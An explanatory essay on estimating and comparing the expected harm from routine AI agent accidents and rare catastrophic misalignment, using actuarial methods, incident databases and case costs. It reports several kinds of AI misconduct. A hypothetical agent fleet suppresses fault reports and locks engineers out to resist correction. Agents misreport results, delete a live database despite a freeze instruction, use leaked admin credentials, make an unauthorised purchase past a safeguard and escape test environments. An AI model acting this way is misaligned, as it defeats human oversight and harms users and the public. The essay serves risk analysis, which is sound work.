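# Routine AI agent accidents and rare catastrophic misalignment: how to estimate and compare the expected harm

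## What is being compared, and how expected loss is calculated

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and uses tools to take actions, such as editing files or sending payments, with little human supervision. Developers build today's agents by connecting large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to databases, payment systems and other software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers could cover agents, cites forecasts for the AI agent market in 2030 that range from about a hundred billion dollars to several trillion.

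AI agents already cause many small losses through deleted files, wrong payments and bad advice. They may also cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended, though the probability is low and disputed. Developers, insurers and governments have limited money for safeguards, so they need a rough idea of how the two harms compare in size.

A routine accident is a loss that an agent causes through error, misunderstanding or unreliability, and that is small enough for those affected to absorb. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes an example. In February 2026 a coding agent was moving the cloud infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. The agent relied on an out-of-date record of what infrastructure existed when it ran a command to tear some down, and it deleted the live database and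 its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from an internal copy.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues objectives its developer or user did not intend. It is catastrophic when capable agents behave this way and cause loss on the scale of a society or larger. This has never happened, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose a utility gives a fleet of highly capable agents control of the software that runs a national power grid, and trains them to keep the number of reported faults low. The agents learn to suppress the reports. When engineers try to withdraw the agents' access, the agents lock them out, because without access they could no longer keep the count down. Real faults accumulate, and the grid fails for weeks. Trout and colleagues report that some experts regard human extinction as the extreme case of catastrophic misalignment.

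### Frequency times severity

Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, split losses into two averages. Frequency is the number of loss events in a period, or per unit of use. Severity is the size of the loss from one event. Multiplying them gives the expected loss:

**expected annual loss = average number of events a year × average loss per event**

*Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a standard actuarial textbook, gives an example with 2,000,000 units of exposure, where a unit might be one car insured for one year. Policyholders make 100,000 claims, so the claim frequency is 5%. The claims cost $300 million in total, so the severity, or average cost per claim, is $3,000. The expected loss per unit is 5% of $3,000, or $150.

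Trout and colleagues apply the same calculation to agents, as severity × probability × usage. They would measure usage directly, for instance by the number of calls to the underlying model, because a company's revenue is a poor guide to it. A firm that occasionally uses an agent to summarise documents has far less exposure than one that runs many customer-service agents.

For a rare event, the average number of occurrences per year is practically the same as its annual probability. *Definition of Risk*, a chapter in a TU Delft engineering textbook, multiplies the probability of each possible event by its damage and adds up the results, in euros per year. The same formula can therefore be used for common and rare harms. One million accidents a year at $100 each give an expected loss of $100 million a year, as does a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening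 in any given year.

### Two risks of $100 million a year

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) called "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk because it equates a rare large harm with a frequent small one. They instead defined risk as a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and its damage. An analyst can plot this list as a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given amount. Expected loss reduces that curve to a single number, the average loss.

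*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits Kaplan and Garrick with the idea of multiplying probability by severity. It uses this method to score an agent's safety, multiplying the chance that the agent breaks a rule by the average seriousness of the breach. The paper leaves this score out of its overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would otherwise look good.

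One of the two sums of $100 million is harder to check than the other. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, which can in principle be counted, and "probability" for a degree of belief. A company can check a claim of one accident per thousand tasks by counting the accidents in its own tasks. Nobody can check a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe that way. If that figure is right, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9%; if the true danger is ten times greater, the chance is still 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show which estimate is right, although the second raises the expected loss to $1 billion a year. Kaplan and Garrick argued that when there is too little data, analysts have only a degree of belief to use and should show how uncertain it is. That seems right, but it means that the two expected losses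 rest on different kinds of evidence even when they share a unit.

Dangers with the same expected loss can also differ in whether recovery is possible. Mamuji and Etkin (2019), in *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, imagine a community that faces two dangers, each with an average loss of 1% of its assets a year. One takes 1% every year, and the community can live with that indefinitely. The other strikes once a century on average, which implies that it takes everything, and the community may never recover. They call it a false equivalence to rank the two as equal.

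How far the argument from recovery applies to a $1 trillion loss depends on who suffers it. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 2001 attacks cost the United States roughly $150 billion and the COVID-19 pandemic roughly $20 trillion, both in 2026 dollars. By that measure, a large economy can recover from a $1 trillion loss. The argument is strongest when the loss approaches everything a community has, with extinction as the limiting case.

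The two losses also fall on different people. Routine accidents mostly hurt the firm that uses the agent, or its customers. After the DataTalks.Club deletion, Alexey Grigorev now pays 10% more for Amazon's cloud service, according to the title of his account, which *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites. Courts can make the responsible company cover a small loss, as they did when Air Canada had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had invented. No company could cover a $1 trillion loss, so most of it would fall on people who had never used the agent or agreed to the risk, and on governments, which Trout and colleagues describe as society's insurer of last resort.

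### Cause and size

"Routine accident" and "catastrophic misalignment" differ in both cause and size. The first term describes a small loss caused by an error, and the second describes an enormous loss caused by an unintended goal. But an error can also cause an enormous loss, and an unintended goal can cause a small one.

| Cause | Small loss | Very large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An agent deletes a customer's files by mistake | A fault in a widely used model stops thousands of firms at once |
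| Unintended goal | An agent misreports its results to earn a better score | Agents take over a power grid and resist correction |

*Risk Decomposition*, an online guide to delegating work to AI systems, gives made-up numbers for all four combinations. In its example, an agent that summarises research has a 0.018 probability of misrepresenting the findings through misunderstanding and a 0.002 probability of doing so strategically. Either costs $5,000. Another agent, which installs software, has a 1-in-20,000 chance of causing a $1 million security breach by error and the same chance of causing one on purpose. The guide separates the causes on the grounds that they will respond differently to progress. More capable agents should make fewer errors but might pursue a wrong goal more effectively. The guide offers no data for this, but if it is true, a combined total would hide two opposite trends.

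Ordinary errors have already caused very large losses. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars in US losses. An AI agent's failure could spread in a similar way. Leaving such events out of the accident total understates the harm from accidents, and counting them as misalignment also overstates the danger from unintended goals.

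A comparison therefore needs a rule for sorting losses. Any loss from error counts as an accident loss, however large. So does money lost through small misaligned acts, because a victim's records will seldom show the cause. Those acts can also serve as precursor events, which are smaller events that show part of the chain a catastrophe would need. They then help in estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but their losses are still counted only once. The catastrophe total includes only society-wide losses caused by misalignment. A usable though arbitrary threshold for "society-wide" is $50 billion, above which Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover. Insurers themselves use "catastrophic" for much smaller losses, of a few hundred million dollars.

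Incidents are hard to sort by cause, and researchers have classified the same one differently. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software platform Replit deleted a company's live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes. Trout and colleagues list this as an alignment failure, in the same category as scheming. Rabanser and colleagues cite it as an example of unreliability, in a paper that excludes value alignment. Kaya and colleagues treat it as a mistake.

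The disagreement comes from the definitions. Trout and colleagues count it as an alignment failure whenever an agent pursues objectives that diverge from the customer's intent, even if the agent simply misunderstood. By that definition, a great many ordinary accidents are alignment failures, so counting alignment failures would be little help in estimating the risk of catastrophe. A narrower test is whether the agent would have done the same thing if it had interpreted the instruction correctly. This test is more useful for estimating that risk, but logs rarely contain enough evidence to determine the result.

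An agent that causes damage may file a false report, or none, to conceal its aim, but a missing report is weak evidence of this. Kaya and colleagues ran thousands of trials in which small language models worked on test databases. In at least one in five of the damaging trials, the agent left no usable report, usually because it had used up its allotted turns before it could write one. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the change. These percentages may not hold for the much larger models that companies deploy.

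The same experiments produced a harder case. Kaya and colleagues restricted the agents' access rights and left an administrator's login details in one of the tables. In 24 of 4,032 trials the agent read and used them, mostly to make a change that its own account was not allowed to make. It was still working on the user's task, but by means nobody had authorised. The loss was trivial, but the event deserves attention as a precursor because agents that take over a grid would also have to get past restrictions on their access.

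### The word "accident"

Some people who work on AI risk object to the word "accident". The forum post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparable) argues that the word excuses developers who should have known better. One commenter objected that it sounds too minor for the end of the world, since people also use it for things like a broken plate.

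Others in the discussion replied that "accident" means only that nobody intended the outcome. People in aviation use it for plane crashes. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the 1979 partial meltdown of an American nuclear reactor, used the word in its name and also assigned plenty of blame. An adjective can convey how severe an accident is, and one participant suggested "catastrophic accident risk".

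The reply answers the complaint about size, because "accident" describes how a loss came about and can apply to a loss of any size. The complaint about blame is still partly right. A company that deploys agents expecting a thousand deletions a year has accepted those deletions, even if it wanted none of them. Participants in the debate also use "accident" more broadly than this comparison does. Many of them count a takeover by misaligned AI as an accident because the developers did not want it, whereas "routine accident" here covers only error.

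### One billion tasks

To use invented numbers, suppose AI agents in an economy perform 1 billion tasks a year. One task in 1,000 ends in an accident, and the average accident costs $100. That makes 1 million accidents a year and an expected annual loss of $100 million, or 10 cents a task. The same economy also faces a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which adds another $100 million to the expected annual loss.

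If agents did twice as many tasks of the same kind, they would cause roughly twice as many accidents. The chance of a catastrophe would not necessarily double, since it may depend more on what the most capable agents can do than on how many invoices the others process. A cost per task therefore makes sense for accidents but can be misleading for catastrophes, so both totals in the example stay in dollars per year.

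To estimate the expected loss from routine accidents, an analyst multiplies the accident rate, which has to come from counts of real events, by the average loss per accident. The analyst then subtracts what human workers would have lost on the same billion tasks and makes an allowance for rare losses so large that a few of them could dominate the total. Insurers' prices and exclusions offer an outside check. The expected loss from catastrophic misalignment requires estimates of its probability and size, both of which are much less certain. Once both totals are available, the analyst can compare them, correct for the tendency to favour harms that are easy to count, and decide how to divide a budget for safeguards.

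## Counting how often agents cause accidents

Public records do not yet give an accident rate for AI agents, so an analyst has to construct one by defining the event, counting how many occurred, dividing by the amount of work agents did, and correcting for unreported events. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why these steps have to stay separate. A raw count of incidents depends on how dangerous each use is, how many uses there are, and how readily people report incidents, so a doubled count could mean that any one of these has doubled.

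### Defining the event

Mengesha and colleagues define events by asking how many harmful events occurred in a given period among given subjects exposed in a given way. For routine accidents, an analyst might ask how many tasks per calendar year ended in an error that cost someone money, among the tasks that companies gave to agents with access to files or accounts. That wording excludes near misses and criminals who use agents to steal.

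People who collect public data on incidents disagree about whether to count near misses. Editors of the AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, accept "near harm" as well as alleged harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only actual harm as an incident and lists events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as hazards. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a collection limited to agents, makes a similar split. It classes the Replit deletion as realised harm. It also includes a June 2025 case in which researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. The registry classes that case as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented any harm to a customer, so of these two events, only the Replit deletion belongs in an accident count.

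Repeated failures are harder to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether the same failure in many deployments is one incident or many as an unsolved question. Suppose a faulty update makes agents at 500 firms delete files, at a cost of $1,000 each. A journalist would report one incident, and insurers might receive 500 claims. Either count gives the right expected loss if the average cost uses the same unit, since 500 losses of $1,000 equal one loss of $500,000. An analyst who takes the number of incidents from the news and the average cost from insurance claims would underestimate the loss by a factor of 500. The running example counts each loss separately.

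### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers to submit news articles, court filings and social media posts, which human editors group by incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. A few people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors had submitted one. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, the database held 1,460 incidents.

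The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at the same point. The OECD takes clusters of news articles from a commercial news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The software processes articles in four-day windows, so it can record a follow-up story a month later as a new incident. The monitor also includes some general articles about trends. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for chatbots and self-harm in the United States, they found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The monitor's greater size is therefore weak evidence that it covers more harm.

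The MIT AI Incident Tracker, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects no cases of its own. A language model reads the AI Incident Database's reports and assigns each incident a type of risk, a cause and a severity. MIT says that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and it warns that voluntary reporting makes the sample biased. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give the breakdown of the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which held 1,498 incidents:

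| Type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

The largest group consists mostly of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which aren't agent accidents because people are using AI to do harm on purpose. The 314 safety failures come closest, but they include a 2018 incident that harmed warehouse workers and another that harmed airline passengers and crew, years before companies deployed agents built on language models. Some agent accidents are probably in other rows, since a classifier could file an agent's accidental leak of customer data under privacy. The number of recorded agent accidents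 could therefore be higher or lower than 314.

Analysts cannot easily pick out agent failures in general incident databases. According to *The Agent Incident Registry*, these databases do not consistently record the details that would identify them, such as which tools and login credentials the system had and what its user had authorized it to do.

### Losses that never reach the news

Before an accident can appear in one of these databases, someone has to detect it, recognise that an AI system caused it, record it and disclose the record. The database's collectors then have to find the record and judge that it fits their definition. Mengesha and colleagues describe these six stages as a funnel. If half of the accidents that reached each stage passed it, only 1 in 64 would reach the database.

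Public counts tend to miss losses inside firms. A company whose agent pays the wrong supplier has little reason to tell a journalist, and Trout and colleagues point out that many disputes end in private settlements. The Air Canada case became public because it went to court, and the DataTalks.Club deletion became public because the owner wrote about it. Companies seldom add to the record later. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents in the AI Incident Database had received an official response since it began collecting them in 2023. Surveys that ask companies about their losses can find some of these cases.

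Other accidents go unnoticed even by the firm. An agent that fails may keep running and produce plausible but wrong results. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The sample leaves out accidents that nobody noticed, since those were never reported. Automatic monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

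Data on chatbots and self-harm show how large the gap between recorded and actual incidents can be. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 4 million conversations in the United States in 2025, a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it when talking to a user at risk. They started with OpenAI's published figures on how often such conversations occur and how often its models respond badly, then extended those figures to other companies' chatbots. The cleaned-up entries in the OECD monitor included four such conversations. Newspapers cover the rare conversation that precedes an injury or a death, and the others leave no public trace. The ratio may differ for agents' errors, but most of those are also too small to be news.

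The same case shows why a denominator is useful. Bad responses rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but conversations with users at risk rose from 4 million to 12 million, so harm per conversation fell by more than 40%. These figures are rough. After allowing for the uncertainty in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that harm per use rose. In the remaining cases, the trend was unclear from the data.

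### Dividing by use

The natural denominator for an agent accident rate is the number of tasks, but Mengesha and colleagues note that usage data are missing or private for most AI harms. Analysts therefore use substitutes. Counting users gives equal weight to someone who asks one question a month and someone who runs a hundred agents all day. The count of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, rises when companies switch to models that reason at length, even if the work stays the same. Spending figures omit models that firms run in-house and understate growth in use when prices fall.

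Counting accidents per task also has a drawback, because tasks vary in length. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete is doubling roughly every four months. A task that takes a person a day offers more chances for error than one that takes a minute, so accidents per task could rise even while the agent makes fewer errors per step.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has made the most ambitious attempt to combine such data. It built one index of incidents and one of usage for 2023 to 2025, covering advanced AI systems in general, not only agents. Each index averages several data series, each scaled to equal 1 in 2023 if the company had data for that year.

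The incident index combines four series. The first covers cases in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or other advanced AI. The second combines content notices OpenAI received under European law, its own content removals, and its reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The third combines Anthropic's reports to the same centre with its account bans. The fourth covers lawsuits, 173 of which met the company's criteria.

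The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed across the industry, and business spending on access to models. The company gave business spending double weight because the other four series mostly reflect consumer use.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents had grown by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%. Dividing 3.77 by 19.26 gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80% in two years.

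The company then repeated the calculation, leaving out one or two data series at a time. Without any one series, the 2025 ratio was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. Without any two, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left out the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so only OpenAI's and Anthropic's own disclosures remained, and the ratio rose sharply. Trout and colleagues attribute the rise to gaps in the companies' 2023 figures. They are probably right, but that also means the finding of a steep decline depends on press and court records.

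Data from OpenAI alone suggest a slower decline than the combined index, which implies a fall of more than half each year. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation cases per message fell by about 12%. OpenAI may have found more violations because it looked harder, in which case the true improvement was larger.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that they have only three annual data points, that some of the 2023 figures are missing, and that the incident index combines actual harm, attempts that a company blocked and allegations in lawsuits. They also suspect that the AI Incident Database records a shrinking share of incidents, because journalists lose interest as AI failures become familiar. If the sources as a whole had captured one fifth as large a share of incidents in 2025 as in 2023, that alone would account for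 the entire 80% decline. Companies that invest in detection also report more cases, which creates a bias in the other direction.

The main problem with applying the index to routine agent accidents is that it measures things like banned accounts, copyright suits and reports of child abuse material, which are almost no evidence of how often an agent deletes the wrong file. The index makes it plausible that AI systems are becoming safer per use, but it does not justify cutting an estimate of agent accidents by 80%.

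Even at face value, the index shows total incidents roughly doubling each year. Expected annual loss depends on that total, so reducing the number of incidents per use lowers the loss only if that number falls faster than usage grows, which it did not in these data.

### Estimating the cases nobody recorded

When two incomplete lists cover the same events, their overlap gives a hint of how many events both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, the tagged share of the second catch should roughly equal the share of the whole population that the biologists caught the first time. Rearranging gives:

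**estimated total = first list × second list ÷ cases on both lists**

Suppose one database holds 300 agent accidents, another holds 200, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second one's 200 cases, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all accidents, the total is 300 ÷ 0.30, or 1,000. The two databases together list 440 different accidents, so 560 are missing from both.

The method assumes that the lists are independent and that every accident has the same chance of appearing on each. Databases built from the news violate both assumptions. An accident reported in hundreds of newspapers will probably appear in both databases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If independent sources would have produced only 30 of the 60 matches, the formula would give 2,000 accidents instead of 1,000. Accidents that never reach the news cannot appear on either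 list, so the overlap can't be used to estimate their number. The estimate of 1,000 is better read as a low estimate of the accidents that journalists covered.

Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the analyst misses that 20 of the 60 shared cases are the same events under different titles, the overlap drops to 40 and the estimate rises to 1,500. Duplicate entries within a list also inflate the estimate. The analyst therefore has to clean both lists before using the formula.

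The existing AI databases are poorly suited to this method. Every case in the MIT tracker comes from the AI Incident Database, so comparing those two would only give the size of the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor is a separate collection, but Mengesha and colleagues think it probably draws on much the same news sources. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes the same problem in aviation. The researchers planned to estimate unrecorded air accidents by comparing a new dataset with two global archives, but dropped the plan because their dataset already included both archives. They concluded that no statistical adjustment for dependence could fix this. Insurance claims or firms' internal logs would make a better second list for agents, because they can include accidents that no journalist has heard of.

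### What companies must report

The correction for unreported incidents can be small where reporting is well organised. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the US aviation regulator learns of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports arrive through one central system, and at least ten others fill gaps.

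AI has nothing comparable. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the term covers deaths or injuries that follow from stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer in ways that materially increase that risk. Catastrophic risk means events such as 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion of damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The DataTalks.Club and Replit deletions would fall far short of those thresholds. The state will start publishing anonymous annual totals in 2027, as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reported, so the law supplied no public count in 2026.

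New York's law adopts California's definition and takes effect in 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities receiving the reports don't have to pool or publish them.

California may extend its incident reporting rules to more loss-of-control incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to do this in September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked outside websites. The recommendations he released on 18 November include expanded incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Reports of loss-of-control incidents would add little to a count of routine accidents such as deleted files and wrong payments, but they would help to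 estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because an agent's escape from a test environment is a precursor event.

Trout and colleagues propose two other sources of data on ordinary losses. Insurers would pool their claims in a shared database, and a US standards agency would set up a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Insurers have often kept claims data to themselves to gain an advantage in pricing, but Trout and colleagues argue that this data will go out of date quickly because agents change so fast, and that most insurers would gain more from sharing. They are less hopeful about voluntary reports of near misses that could embarrass a developer, and they want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.

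Reporting requirements can also discourage candour. Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries and found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching safety lessons and punishing offenders, because people hesitate to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. They suggest a separate channel for each purpose. US aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting schemes, for pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and others.

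Calculating an accident rate requires both a count of accidents and data on usage, and better incident reports would supply only the count. Trout and colleagues list what a shared database should record, including the type of system, the harm, the estimated loss and the cause, but they do not include how many tasks the agent had completed without trouble. Model providers hold much of the usage data.

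### One accident per 1,000 tasks

A firm can avoid many of these problems by checking a random sample of its own agents' work. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 tasks and find 10 costly accidents. The observed rate is 1 per 1,000, but because of chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. If staff had reported only 2 of the 10, the firm could estimate the number of accidents in later years by multiplying staff reports by five, as long as reporting habits stayed the same. Reviewers will overlook some errors, so even a careful sample is likely to underestimate the rate.

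The running example applies this invented rate to all 1 billion tasks, which gives 1 million accidents a year. If the rate comes from a sample of the size described above, the true total could be anywhere from about 500,000 to 1.8 million. At 1 million a year, agents would cause 314 accidents, the number of safety failures in the MIT tracker, in less than three hours. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would give 100,000 accidents a year, and no public database could show whether that or 1 million was closer to the truth.

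The total would also change quickly. If usage and incidents in the example grew as they did in the company's index, agents would perform 4.5 billion tasks the next year and cause 2 million accidents, or about 1 per 2,250 tasks. The number of accidents would rise even though agents would be more than twice as reliable per task.

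## Estimating what an accident costs

The accident estimate also needs severity, the loss from one event. Severity is often harder to find than frequency, because much of an accident's cost is staff time and interrupted work, and few firms publish figures for either. The public figures come mostly from lawsuits, and many of them are unpaid demands.

### The parts of the cost

Trout and colleagues divide a company's losses from agents into first-party losses and legal liability. First-party losses are damage to the company's own systems, data, operations or reputation. Legal liability arises when an agent harms a customer, a business partner or a member of the public, who then sues. The table splits these into smaller parts and roughly shows what an outsider can find out about each.

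| Part of the cost | Public record |
|---|---|
| Repair and rework | Rarely any, since the cost is staff time |
| Downtime | Often for outages of public services, but seldom with a cost |
| Lost data | Only if the owner or the press reports it |
| Lost customers | Seldom, unless the firm sues |
| Compensation | Court awards are public, but private settlements usually are not |
| Legal fees | Mostly where a court orders one side to pay them |
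| Fines | Usually, because regulators announce them |
| Injury or death | Official records exist, but they seldom mention an AI system |

Adding up these parts can count the same money twice. If a passenger overpays by $600 because of a chatbot's wrong answer and the airline refunds the $600, the total loss is $600, not $1,200, because the refund only moves the loss from the passenger to the airline. A fine moves money from a company to the government, so it counts as a loss to the company but not to the whole economy. Legal fees count as a loss to both, since the lawyers could have spent their time on something else.

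### Sums paid, sums claimed and sums unknown

The best-known cases differ in what kind of system caused the harm and in whether anyone has paid for it.

| Case | System | Paid or ordered | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's refund advice | Chatbot | C$812.02 | C$880 |
| Replit's deleted database | Agent | Refund of unknown size promised | No known claim |
| Operator's grocery purchase | Agent | $31.43 spent | No known claim |
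| Wolf River Electric v. Google | AI search summary | Nothing awarded by January 2026 | $24.7 million, later $110–210 million |
| Wrongful-death suits | Chatbots | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the Replit and Operator cases involve agents, and $31.43 is the only definite sum from either. The other cases can help show what a wrong answer costs, but an analyst should not include them in a total for agent accidents.

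*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, gives the most detailed cost breakdown. Jake Moffatt booked two last-minute flights after a grandmother's death, relying on a chatbot's answer that passengers could apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Air Canada did not allow applications after travel. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The fares and taxes listed in the ruling imply damages of C$670.88, C$20 more than the award, because two of the ruling's sums are each off by C$10.

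The award also leaves out the time people spent on the dispute. Moffatt had no lawyer and waited 15 months from the first flight to the ruling. Air Canada's staff exchanged emails with Moffatt, and an employee represented the company before the tribunal. If the staff spent ten hours on the case at C$50 an hour (both figures are invented), that would add C$500, almost as much as the damages. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that the ruling leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI.

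The amount of data lost in the Replit accident is better known than the cost. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Tom's Hardware gives 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, but those numbers come from the agent's own account.

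Lemkin first thought that nobody could restore the data. He then found that a rollback worked, according to posts that LatestLY reproduced. If recreating each record would have cost $20, an analyst who stopped at the first news reports would have put the loss at about $48,000, when the actual harm may have been a few days of disruption. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to refund Lemkin "for the trouble", as NDTV reported, without naming a sum. Replit also began separating customers' test databases from their live ones that weekend. That work should prevent later accidents too, so counting its full cost against this one would overstate the loss.

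*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report on legal liability for AI agents, describes a small but well-documented accident. In February 2025, Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs. Fowler, a Washington Post reporter, had logged Operator in to his grocery account but had not authorised it to buy anything. OpenAI had built in a safeguard that was supposed to prevent purchases without permission. If Fowler could use the eggs, he lost less than he paid. Haykel warns that the same failure might have allowed much larger purchases, which is a reason to expect some larger losses from agents but not to raise the estimate for this accident.

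Two other cases from Haykel's report show how an estimate could be too low or too high. In April 2025, a support chatbot for Cursor, a coding assistant, invented a rule that limited each subscription to one device. Many customers cancelled and the company issued refunds, but Haykel gives no figure for the loss. In December 2023, users tricked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a car worth about $70,000 for $1. Haykel mentions no sale, so the $70,000 is probably not a loss.

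### A claim for up to $210 million

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has made the largest claim in the table. According to the complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), Google's AI search summaries falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. One of the sources Google cited was the attorney general's announcement of a real lawsuit, but Wolf River was not among the ten parties listed there.

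PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, reports that Wolf River documented $388,000 in cancelled contracts. Three customers account for most of that. One cancelled a solar system worth $39,680, another cancelled a $150,000 contract, and a non-profit organisation dropped projects worth $174,044. In a letter served with the complaint in March 2025, however, Wolf River put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that by June the company's estimate was $110 million to $210 million. The top of that range is about 540 times the value of the documented cancellations.

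The gap doesn't prove that Wolf River exaggerated, because the three cancellations date from March 2025, while the $24.7 million covers the year before, and customers who choose another installer seldom explain why. But the company lost less than the documented $388,000 on those three contracts, since the contract price includes panels and labour that it no longer has to supply. At a hypothetical profit margin of 20%, it would have lost $77,600. Some of the customers may have bought panels from a competitor, in which case the economy lost less than Wolf River did.

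No court had ruled on the substance of the claim by January 2026, when a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, the case is much stronger than some earlier suits over false AI statements because Wolf River appears to have evidence of lost business.

Similar suits have ended in very different ways. PPC Land reports that a Georgia court rejected a radio host's suit against OpenAI, and that the activist Robby Starbuck settled with Meta, which then took him on as an adviser. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that a Munich court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims from an AI summary and pay 80% of the legal costs, but Google said it would appeal. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac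 is seeking at least $1.5 million over a summary that falsely called him a sex offender. He lost at least one concert booking, which was probably worth far less than he is claiming.

An analyst can record a pending claim as a range from zero to the sum demanded, but recording the full demand as a loss assumes that the plaintiff will win everything. Nina Brown, a media law professor quoted by PPC Land, expects companies to settle the cases they are likely to lose. If she is right, the public record will include the suits that companies win and the sums that plaintiffs demand, but the settlement payments, which are the most informative figures, will stay private.

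The gravest suits concern deaths. Trout and colleagues cite them as a sign that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. Haykel's report cites a suit against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over a teenager's suicide. The suit was pending in August 2025, and the report gives no sum. These cases concern conversations with chatbots, so any damages awarded to the families would not count toward a total for agents. The cases are also weak evidence of a trend in agents' accidents, although agents that handle medical care or machinery could cause deaths.

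### What companies report in surveys

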